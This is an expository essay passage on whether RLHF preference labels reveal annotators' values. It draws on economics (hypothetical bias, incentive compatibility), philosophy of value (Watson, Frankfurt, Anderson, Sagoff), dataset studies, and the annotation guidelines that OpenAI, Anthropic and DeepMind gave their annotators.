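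John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 such studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. The overstatement was smaller for private goods, which people buy for themselves, than for public goods such as environmental protection. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) analysed 28 studies and reported a median ratio of 1.35 but a mean of about 2.6, because a few studies had very large ratios. Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu (2018) gathered more than a hundred studies and again found a median of about 1.4. So the typical overstatement is moderate, but some are very large, and a researcher with only a hypothetical answer can't easily tell how overstated it is.

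None of these ratios can be used to correct preference labels, because they compare sums of money and an annotator choosing between two answers names no price. But answers can have drawbacks that affect users and usually don't affect annotators. The company pays annotators for the time they spend reading a long answer, while users read it in their own time. Users may also be harmed by following confident medical advice that was pleasant to read. If the analogy with hypothetical bias holds, annotators should give too little weight to drawbacks that affect only users. The payment experiments make this prediction reasonable, but they didn't test it.

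### When people have a reason to answer truthfully

Carson and Theodore Groves argued in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007) that the usual contrast between real and hypothetical choices is too crude. They asked whether the respondent has something to gain from a truthful answer. For that, the respondent must think the answer might influence what happens and must care about the result. They call a question that meets both conditions consequential. If either condition fails, every answer is equally good for the respondent, and economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say.

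Respondents can still gain by answering a consequential question falsely. Suppose a survey asks whether you would donate to a new park. Saying yes may help start the fundraising, and you can later give nothing. But if the question is a single yes-or-no vote on a park funded by a compulsory tax, voting yes when you don't think the park is worth the tax can only bring about a result you don't want. A question is "incentive compatible" if answering truthfully is the respondent's best strategy.

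The Alaskan survey took roughly this form. Most preference labels meet the conditions less well. Let p be the chance that one label changes how the finished model behaves, V the benefit to the annotator if it does, and c the cost of reading both answers with care. The annotator gets the same wage for either pick, so the wage cancels out, and the gain from a careful, honest choice is

gain = p × V − c

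Suppose a better model would be worth $100 to the annotator, and the chance that their choice makes the difference is one in 100,000. The expected benefit, p × V, is then a tenth of a cent. If careful reading takes seven cents' worth of the annotator's time, the amount MTurk workers in the negotiation study earned per choice, self-interest alone would lead them to click without reading.

Annotators clearly do more than that, since their choices are fairly repeatable and reward models can predict them. They may be conscientious, interested in the task, or worried that the company will reject careless work. Worry about rejection gives them a stake in what they pick, but it also gives them a reason to pick whatever they think the checker will count as correct. An annotator who has no stake in comparing two poems also has no reason to lie, unlike a customer negotiating over a price, who gains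 by hiding how much they want something.

Annotators who do care how the model turns out may have an incentive to exaggerate, depending on the format of the task. Suppose a developer averages ten people's ratings of an answer. Nine of them give an average of 60 out of 100, and the tenth thinks the answer deserves 70. If the tenth annotator honestly rates it 70, the average rises to 61, but a rating of 100 would raise it to 64, which is closer to what they want. An annotator who only chooses between two answers can't exaggerate in this way. But each label also affects how a reward model scores other answers, so a determined annotator could still misreport a choice to influence those scores.

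### What the annotator can see

Paid labels have one clear advantage over most survey questions, which is that annotators can read what they are judging instead of having to imagine it. Someone who answers "How important is it that an AI model is honest?" has to imagine the situations in which honesty would matter and what its drawbacks might be. The Alaskan households similarly had to imagine an oil spill that the escort ships would prevent. An annotator compares two complete answers, one of which may be honest about something unwelcome.

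However, annotators can't always tell how good an answer is by reading it. They can read two poems and know which they enjoy more, but they would have to cook two recipes to find out which is better, and the results of career advice might take years to appear. The label is therefore closest to a revealed preference when people only want to read the answer.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) call participants' ratings of model answers "contextual preferences". They explain in a footnote that calling them revealed preferences would misrepresent economists, who use that term for a set of assumptions that let them infer preferences from choices. "Contextual preference" carries no such assumptions. It means that a person rated particular answers a certain way in one conversation, without implying that they would want the same elsewhere. The term also distinguishes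 the ratings from the stated preferences that the same participants gave in a survey beforehand.

### Labellers' beliefs about the system

Daniel Hausman's argument implies that two annotators who want the same thing may choose differently because they have different beliefs. In some tasks, these beliefs are about what the AI system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the car should take the longer one if it makes mistakes.

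Suppose, for example, that the inland road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 1 if the car arrives and −1 if it goes over the edge. A labeller who expects the car to fall with probability q values the cliff road at (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. If q is 0.2, the value is 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the labeller will choose the cliff road about 65% of the time. If q is 0.7, the value is −0.4 and the prediction is about 40%. Both labellers want the car to arrive quickly and safely, but a reward model that ignores their beliefs would treat the difference in their choices as a disagreement about speed and safety.

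Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs change labels by asking 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error, while the other drove more cautiously.

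The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and evened up the groups, leaving 46 participants in each. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further towards caution than a randomly chosen person from the competent-car group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

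The experiment gives good but limited evidence that beliefs matter. The analysis used only choices that participants made with extreme confidence, so it doesn't show how beliefs affect hesitant ones. The crash video might also have made people more nervous about driving in general, without changing what they thought of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's replies as more negative about the car's safety. That supports the explanation that beliefs about the car changed the choices, although people who have just watched a crash would probably mention it anyway.

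Labellers' mistaken beliefs about a system can also make it perform worse after training. In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that took a random action half the time. It scored −8.45 on average when the simulated labeller assumed it never acted at random, and −7.36 when the labeller knew how often it did. The researchers recommend telling labellers about a system's limits and showing them representative examples of its behaviour. They warn that a developer could use the same technique to steer the labels by hiding the system's failures.

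The participants judged cars, and chatbot answers may work differently, but the same thing could happen with them. Two annotators may care equally about accuracy but disagree about an answer that tells the user to check a recent source, as GPT-4's answer about the South African president did. An annotator who thinks chatbots often invent facts may favour that answer, while one who trusts chatbots may find the advice a waste of time.

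### Users, voters and subscribers

Hired annotators have the least at stake of the people who choose between AI models. The table compares five kinds of chooser.

| Person | Whose question is it? | Do they need the answer? | What does the choice change for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor labelling a customer's prompt | The customer's | No | Nothing, if the company accepts the work |
| Paid PRISM participant | Their own | Sometimes | Which model continues the conversation |
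| Chatbot user who rates an answer | Their own | Usually | Very little, as they already have the answer |
| Unpaid visitor who votes on Arena | Their own | Sometimes | Very little, as they already have both answers |
| Subscriber who switches to another model | Their own | Usually | Later answers and the monthly bill |

PRISM participants earned £9 an hour whatever ratings they gave, but the highest-rated model supplied the next answers in the conversation. Anthropic's annotators likewise continued from the answer they chose. This gives participants who care about the conversation some reason to pick the better answer, but no reason to report accurately how the remaining answers compare or how much better the winner was.

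A user who rates an answer to their own question knows why they asked and may already have tried the advice. Someone who has run a piece of code and found that it works has better evidence than any annotator who only read it. Such ratings are unusually well informed, but they are still stated preferences because, like restaurant reviews, they report on something the user has already received and don't change it.

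Visitors to Arena choose to spend their time there, which reveals some motive, perhaps curiosity or a wish to use expensive models for free. Voting takes one click. Arena shows the names of the two models only after the vote, so a visitor who mainly wants to see the names has a reason to vote, and any choice will reveal them. The visitor's advantage over a contractor is that the visitor asked the question and no employer will check the choice.

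A subscriber who cancels one service and pays for another makes the most consequential choice of the five, and the closest to a purchase in Samuelson's sense. This choice is also the least informative about particular answers, because the new service may be cheaper or faster, work better with the subscriber's other software, or be the one their colleagues use. The subscriber may also have switched because of a review that turns out to be wrong. A preference label has few consequences for the person choosing, but it isolates a difference between two answers.

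Even the subscriber's choice can't be read as a simple ranking of products. Someone might switch from the service they consider best to a competitor's because they object to how the first company treats its workers. Sen would call this acting from commitment, but the sales figures would record it as a preference for the competitor's model.

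## The difference between preferring and valuing

Even if annotators chose carefully between answers, their choices would show what they prefer, which may differ from what they value. A person prefers one answer to another if they favour it in a comparison, for whatever reason. A value gives a person reasons in many situations. Someone who values honesty has a reason to tell a shopkeeper about an undercharge, to think less of a charming liar and to want candid answers from a chatbot. An annotator may prefer a candid answer just because they like its short sentences.

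### Desires that people don't endorse

Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that people can desire things they don't value. One example is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no merit in the injury, not even a small merit outweighed by other considerations. More often, people see some good in what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they think it deserves.

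Watson held that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admitted that few people have a complete view of such a life, but thought that everyone has long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

On this account, whether a desire expresses a value depends on where it comes from, not on what it is a desire for. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they enjoy meals or because they want to be well nourished, and an observer who only watches them eat can't tell which. Upbringing can also produce desires that don't express values. Watson describes a person who is still reluctant to divorce but no longer sees any justification for staying married. Similarly, an annotator whose teachers disapproved of slang might keep picking formal answers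 even if they believe slang is harmless.

Watson thought that values must show up in behaviour to some extent. If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value in suitable circumstances, that would count against their having it. Choices can therefore be evidence about what a person values, though they don't settle it.

Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction four years earlier, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), between first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires, which are about what to want. He imagines an addict who hates the addiction, struggles against it and always gives in. This addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. Another addict takes the drug without caring which desire wins, but a record of what each of them took would look the same.

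Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that a person might not care about that one either. In his view, people usually start by asking what is worth doing, and the answer shapes which desires they want to be moved by. Frankfurt's theory suggests asking annotators which of their desires they want to act on, while Watson's suggests asking what they think is worthwhile, and asking only which answer is better covers neither question.

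### Ways of valuing, and the roles people value in

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. People love their children, respect their colleagues and feel awe at a mountain range, and each attitude has its own standards for what to feel, notice and do. Parents who love a child are proud when the child does well and alarmed when the child is in danger. If someone chose a child's company over other people's but felt neither pride nor alarm, we would doubt that they loved the child. A choice is therefore one of several signs of valuing, and a reward score represents every way of valuing an answer as an amount.

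Mark Sagoff's *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) adds that people judge differently as consumers and as citizens. Sagoff asked students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wilderness area in California. Few expected to visit the wilderness as it was, and many more said they would visit once it was developed, but almost all the students thought the government was wrong to allow the resort. An economist who recorded only where the students would spend their holidays would have concluded that they favoured the plan.

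Some critics accept the example but not the two roles. Russell Keat's *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) suggests that the conflict is between two sets of values that people in a culture share, one about protecting nature and the other about consumption. According to Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Raymond Kopp argued that preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society, so economists can take them into account. Sagoff's later book *Price, Principle and the Environment* attacks the next step, in which economists treat a person's reasons for protecting nature as benefits to that person.

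Kopp is right that the word "preference" can cover ethical judgements, but this makes a preference stated without a reason harder to interpret, because it could be either a taste or a judgement. An annotator may enjoy a chatbot's jokes about a politician and also think that a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't make them. Either attitude could decide which answer the annotator calls better, and the label wouldn't show which one did.

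### A flattering answer and a steak recipe

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot for feedback on a short story. One answer praises it warmly. The other says the middle drags and the ending is predictable. Maya sincerely says she values candour, but she picks the praise, as people sometimes do in experiments on flattery.

Maya's wish for encouragement may have been stronger than she thinks it should be. It may also have changed her judgement for a while, since Watson noted that a desire can make its object seem worthwhile only as long as the desire lasts. Or she may have decided that encouragement matters more than candour for a first draft, and so put one of her values ahead of another. She may have thought the criticism was wrong and the praise more honest. Or she may value candour less than she says.

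One pick does little to distinguish between these explanations, but a long series can count against the claim that Maya values candour. Suppose people who value candour pick the flattering answer half the time, and people who don't value it do so 70% of the time. One flattering pick then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which only slightly lowers the odds that she values candour. Ten flattering picks out of ten have a ratio of 0.71¹⁰, or about 0.03, which is strong evidence that she doesn't, if the two rates are right. Nobody knows the real rates, and they would depend on how harsh the criticism was.

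Suppose Tom, a vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to eat animals, works as an annotator and compares two steak recipes. One gives the steps in order, with times and temperatures, and the other is muddled. Tom sincerely prefers the clearer recipe. His choice doesn't conflict with his values or express approval of steak, because people can judge which of two things is better without valuing either.

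Both recipes contain beef, so Tom's view about eating animals gives him no reason to pick one over the other. A meat-eater would also pick the clearer recipe, so Tom's choice isn't evidence for either view (the likelihood ratio is 1). Replacing one of the recipes with a lentil dish wouldn't necessarily help, because the user asked for steak and Tom might pick the steak recipe just because it answers the question.

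Maya's label may conflict with something she values. Tom's label is unrelated to one of his firmest convictions and is at most evidence that he values clarity, which he may value only because it helps the user cook.

### The case against treating preferences as values

Li describes a common assumption in AI research that preferences are concrete expressions of values, so that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption, arguing that preferences leave out the content of values and that a single scale can't represent values that resist comparison.

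Their first argument relies on a distinction between thin and thick concepts. "Preference" is thin, because it means only that someone ranks one option above another, for whatever reason. Honesty, humour and health are thick, because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. If we know only that a person preferred an answer, we can't tell whether they liked its honesty or its humour, so we can't reliably predict what they would want in a new situation.

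Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge answers only by candour and kindness, each scored out of ten. Ana weights the two equally, and Ben gives candour twice the weight of kindness.

| Answer | Candour | Kindness | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

Ana and Ben both pick A over B, so their labels for that pair are identical. But given C and D, Ana would pick D and Ben would pick C.

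More comparisons would reveal the difference between Ana and Ben if researchers already knew that candour and kindness mattered most and could score every answer for both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that values can generally be identified and scored like this. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for instance, you have to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer would help them do it. They think choices alone may contain too little information to recover a concept like helpfulness.

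The mathematics of choice adds another difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a standard model in which the probability of choosing an option c depends on its expected utility, E[U(c)], and on a number β for how reliably the person chooses the better option:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

With two options, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward gap equals β times the difference in utility. A 75% choice rate implies a reward gap of about 1.10, which could come from a utility difference of 1.10 and a β of 1, or from a difference of 2.20 and a β of 0.5. The same choice rate therefore fits both a careful annotator with a mild preference and a careless annotator with a strong one. It even fits someone with a negative β, who tends to choose what they like less. Ruling out a negative β requires background knowledge about people beyond the choices themselves.

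Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. A reward model can't represent this, because either one option scores higher or the two score the same.

Philosophers often test for incomparability by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose annotators split evenly between answers A and B, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same score. Someone then fixes a spelling mistake in A, and 90% of annotators choose the corrected version over the original. The score gap between the two versions is 2.20, so the formula predicts that 90% will also choose the corrected version over B. But if annotators find A and B incomparable, the split between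 the corrected version and B may stay near 50%.

A split that stays near 50% wouldn't prove that the answers are incomparable, because half the annotators might firmly favour A and the other half B, in which case the correction would change nobody's mind. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly or let them say that they can't compare the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, but those experiments weren't on chatbot answers.

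One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and decides. A preference label records the decision. If the task requires a choice, someone who couldn't complete the weighing still produces a label, which looks like any other.

### Preferences as evidence of values

A defender of preference labels can accept most of this and reply that preferences need only be evidence of values. The height of mercury in a thermometer is excellent evidence of temperature, though it isn't temperature itself. Similarly, Maya's picks could be evidence of how much she values candour, even if they don't show what she means by candour.

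In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued that people's preferences are evidence of what makes them better off only if they are self-interested, well informed and good judges of what is good for them. Many economists had assumed that people are better off, by definition, when they get what they prefer. A shopper who tries on two pairs of shoes and buys the more comfortable pair meets all three conditions. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay for a child's music lessons isn't acting out of self-interest, so the choice is poor evidence that the lessons make the parent better off.

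Hausman and McPherson were writing about welfare, so their conditions need some changes before they apply to values. A parent's sacrifice for a child's education is little evidence of the parent's own welfare, but it is very good evidence that the parent values the child's education. To infer values from choices, we should replace the condition that people are self-interested with the condition that they choose by their own standards, because otherwise their choices may reflect what somebody else values.

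Contractors who label customers' prompts mostly aren't choosing in their own interest, because they won't use the answers. Their labels are therefore weak evidence of what would benefit them, but can still reflect their values. Participants in PRISM asked their own questions, so they come closer to choosing in their own interest. Whether annotators choose by their own standards depends largely on the developer's instructions.

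Annotators often can't tell whether an answer is true by reading it. An annotator who values accuracy but can't check a drug dose may pick the answer that looks more accurate. That choice could be good evidence that the annotator cares about accuracy, but a developer who trained on it would reward the appearance of accuracy.

To judge well, an annotator has to recognise the quality in question and give it a weight they would stand by later. Expertise helps with recognition, so a chemist will spot errors in a chemistry answer that other annotators miss. But a chemistry degree doesn't make anyone better at noticing that praise has swayed them. An annotator may know exactly which answer is more candid and still misjudge how much its candour should count.

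The evidential reply therefore answers the objection that preferences and values are different things, but researchers who rely on it have to show that its conditions hold for their dataset. The conditions are most likely to hold when people ask their own questions about subjects they know and the two answers visibly differ in the quality under study. The reply works less well against the argument about incomparable values, because if annotators have to choose, their labels can't be direct evidence that they found the answers impossible to compare.

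### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Researchers who treat preferences as evidence of values should be able to say what the values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers to see how many of them did so. They started from four influential papers, including those on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and kept those with values as a central topic. Two of the reviewers coded each paper.

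They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Nevertheless, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% didn't say which group's values they meant.

The sample partly explains the reliance on preferences, because papers that cite research on learning from human feedback will tend to use human feedback. The figures therefore describe this branch of AI research, not everyone who writes about AI and values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, also concludes that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely.

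The coding was less reliable than the exact percentages suggest. Smart and colleagues give average agreement as about 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average 70%. On whether a paper defines value, pairs of reviewers agreed 75% of the time. If each reviewer had answered "no" at random for 79% of papers, they would have agreed on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

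κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.24

Smart and colleagues report an average of 0.22 for this question, which is low, and 0.47 for whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. The review is therefore good evidence that most of these papers don't define values clearly, but the true share could differ noticeably from 79%.

Researchers sometimes leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote one paper's assumption that catastrophic behaviour can be prevented without first solving philosophical questions about human values. But they go too far when they say that optimising for preferences commits a developer to believing that values are static and have a single dimension. A developer can use a single score as a rough tool without believing either. The problem arises when the developer then describes the result as alignment with human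 values.

### Reading values off a dataset

Some researchers examine the text of a preference dataset to find out which values it contains. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, searched nine journals for articles on "human value" and sorted the values they found into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items, scoring 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The team used these labels to train a classifier, which reached about 80% accuracy, and ran it on three full datasets. The table gives the share of items in three of the categories.

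| Category | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour information over values such as justice. That fairly describes what the conversations are about. The researchers classify a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as wisdom and knowledge, and a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking. In both examples, the category comes mainly from what the user asked.

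The figures are almost no evidence of what annotators favoured, because the chosen and rejected texts have nearly the same shares in each category. Texts about wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Similar shares would be expected if the category depends on the topic, since both texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last answer. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations its input may not have included the answers that differed.

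The other two columns don't describe choices. For WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of paired answers, the team analysed the first answer in each pair, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. The Alpaca items were instructions, each with a single answer.

*Value Imprint* is more useful for checking which topics a dataset covers. If under 2% of a dataset concerns justice and rights, its labels provide little evidence of how annotators judge such questions. Obi and colleagues also found offensive content in some chosen answers, which a developer would want to know about before training.

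*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying the choices themselves. The researchers had the language model GPT-4-turbo tag the texts in 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset for 19 features. Two were helpfulness and harmlessness, the qualities Anthropic wanted to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised the score from a reward model trained partly on this dataset. They compared texts that shared a prompt, so the prompt's topic can't account for the result.

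All else being equal, the reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text. An earlier version that had not trained on Anthropic's data scored harmless text 0.85 points lower. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points between the two versions. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a gap of 2.09 points would mean that annotators chose the harmless text 89% of the time. The reversal on harmlessness is good evidence that training on the labels led the reward model to favour text that GPT-4-turbo classifies as harmless.

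The annotators' idea of harmlessness is less clear. GPT-4-turbo gave both texts the same tags for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so these tags can't explain most of the annotators' choices. The reward model also scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs, and in many of those GPT-4-turbo agreed with the reward model rather than the annotator. The annotator may have made a mistake, or may have cared about something that neither model detected. Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when researchers use language models to judge the alignment of other language models.

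Even perfectly accurate labels wouldn't show that annotators value harmlessness. In Anthropic's harm task, annotators chose which answer was more harmful, and someone who didn't mind harmful text could have chosen correctly.

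## Instructions and whose standard an annotator applies

Developers give annotators instructions that range from a single question to several pages of rules and examples. Annotators who follow them closely may apply the developer's standards rather than their own. The label alone doesn't show whose standards the annotator applied, so anyone inferring values from it has to know what the developer asked for, whom it hired and how it checked the work.

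### What three companies told their annotators

Ouyang and colleagues published long excerpts from the detailed guidelines OpenAI gave its annotators for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Annotators had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the guidelines explained each word with examples. For example, a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble, and a truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" points out that she didn't go to jail.

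When the three qualities conflicted, the guidelines usually ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But annotators were supposed to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loan applications. In borderline cases, they could ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

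When the same company collected labels for training, it told annotators to put helpfulness first. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one answer explains how while the other refuses. A conscientious annotator would pick the explanation under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. Someone who inferred values from the training labels would conclude that the annotator cares more about helpfulness than about preventing harm, while someone who used the evaluation labels would conclude the opposite.

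OpenAI also selected people who agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also graded the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

A cutoff like this can considerably change the makeup of a workforce. Suppose half the applicants share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree with them on 65%. If passing requires agreement on at least 75% of 40 test comparisons, about 84% of the like-minded applicants would pass, but only about 12% of the others. Like-minded people would make up 87% of those who passed, up from half of applicants.

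While the annotators worked, Ouyang and colleagues answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The other influences they listed included the annotators' own preferences and the customers' choice of prompts. The annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the guidelines and screening left room for individual judgement.

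InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what is known. An annotator given that instruction would have had a reason to pick GPT-4's answer about the South African president, which advised checking a recent source, even if they personally found such advice irritating.

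Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their annotators more freedom, asking them to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer and mostly letting them use their own intuitions about what that meant. They selected workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, rather than for agreement with anyone else. The researchers' own choices later matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. This could be because the workers applied their own standards or because some of them were careless.

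Anthropic still gave its workers some guidance to supplement their own intuitions. An expanded set of instructions included sample answers with verdicts. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the assistant invents a figure of $317. Anthropic called this a terrible response and added, "Never reward such behavior!" It also told workers that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and should refuse highly inappropriate requests. The team discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack, and explained in one message that it wanted the model to learn to be "appropriately humble".

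In its expanded instructions, Anthropic told workers to be very suspicious of web links, because the assistant had no internet access and often made them up. But Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. So annotators may not apply the developer's standard even when instructed to, especially if doing so takes extra effort.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two main tasks that DeepMind gave annotators when training a chatbot called Sparrow. In one, they picked the best of several answers. In the other, they read one of 23 rules, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. One rule prohibited Sparrow from offering financial advice but allowed it to answer general questions about investment. An annotator who thought chatbots should give financial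 advice could still report accurately that Sparrow had broken this rule.

DeepMind wrote specific rules because earlier research had found broad terms such as "toxicity" ambiguous. Annotators had to complete a tutorial and pass comprehension checks, but they still disagreed about some conversations, partly because some of the rules were unclear. DeepMind trained one reward model on annotators' preferences and another on their reports of broken rules, so anyone studying the data can distinguish judgements about quality from judgements about compliance.

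All three sets of instructions date from 2022. The 2025 documentation that Chalkidis surveyed doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic now tells annotators.

### How much an instructed choice reveals

Suppose a company's guidelines say that its chatbot should refuse to write jokes about religion. Annotators compare a refusal with a joke. Of those who personally favour such refusals, 95% pick the refusal. Of those who oppose them, 90% pick it too, because they are following the guidelines. The likelihood ratio of a refusal pick is

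0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Suppose an annotator is equally likely to favour or oppose refusals before we see their choice. With the guideline, one refusal pick would raise the probability that they favour refusals from 50% to only about 51%. If 80% of those in favour and 30% of those opposed would pick the refusal without the guideline, those in favour would be about 2.7 times as likely to pick it, and the same pick would raise the probability to about 73%.

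Under the guideline, picking the joke reveals more about an annotator than picking the refusal. Annotators who oppose refusals pick the joke 10% of the time, and those who favour refusals pick it 5% of the time, so a joke pick halves the odds that the annotator favours refusals. But a company that checks labels against its guidelines will probably correct or discard these picks as mistakes.

Collecting more labels helps less than one might expect. If a fraction f of the annotators favour refusals, the share of refusal picks is

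share = 0.90 + 0.05f

The share is therefore 90% if none of the annotators favour refusals, and 95% if all of them do. A measurement error of one percentage point would change the estimate of f by 20 points. A very large dataset could make the measurement precise enough, but the researcher would also need to know the 90% and 95% figures, which developers don't usually measure.

Guidelines affect some comparisons much more than others. If two answers follow every rule and differ only in humour, annotators have to use their own taste or guess what the company would like. Labels in the same dataset can therefore reveal anywhere from almost nothing to a good deal about annotators' own standards.

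### Extending judgements, supplying evidence and exercising authority

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear what role they want annotators' judgements to play. Coyne describes three possible roles, which we can illustrate with a chatbot that quotes offensive song lyrics.

If annotators are there to *extend* the designers' judgement, they should work out whether the designers would find the quotation acceptable. The designers can't judge every case themselves, but they are free to overrule an annotator who guesses wrong.

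If annotators supply *evidence*, their judgements give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether the lyrics are accurate, or about public opinion, such as whether most people find them offensive.

If annotators exercise *authority*, they decide whether the chatbot should quote the lyrics, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". One annotator doesn't have this authority, but a randomly chosen group that represents the public might, particularly if the company has agreed to accept its decisions.

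The table sets out what Coyne thinks each role requires.

| Role | Whom to hire | Typical question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with designers' own labels | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | A majority is usually enough |
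| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Good performance in most of these roles reveals little about an annotator's values. Someone who accurately predicts company policy understands the company, and someone who spots a wrong drug dose knows about medicine. A person who never takes offence might be excellent at predicting what offends other people. To learn about annotators' own values, a developer would do better to ask a representative sample what they themselves find offensive, or what they think the system should be allowed to say. Even then, someone who takes representing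 the public seriously might answer as they think the public would want.

Coyne argues that combining roles can defeat their purpose. Suppose a company recruits a representative sample to decide how its chatbot should discuss a disputed election, then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff too often. With the pass rates in the screening example, a group that began evenly split would end up with 87% sharing the staff's view. Its majority vote would mostly match what the staff thought, but the company could still say it had consulted the public.

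Extending designers' judgement also tends to conflict with supplying evidence, because annotators can't follow the designers' opinion and correct it at the same time. The two don't conflict when the designers only want the truth, or want to know what the public thinks. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries are fairly good at finding the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

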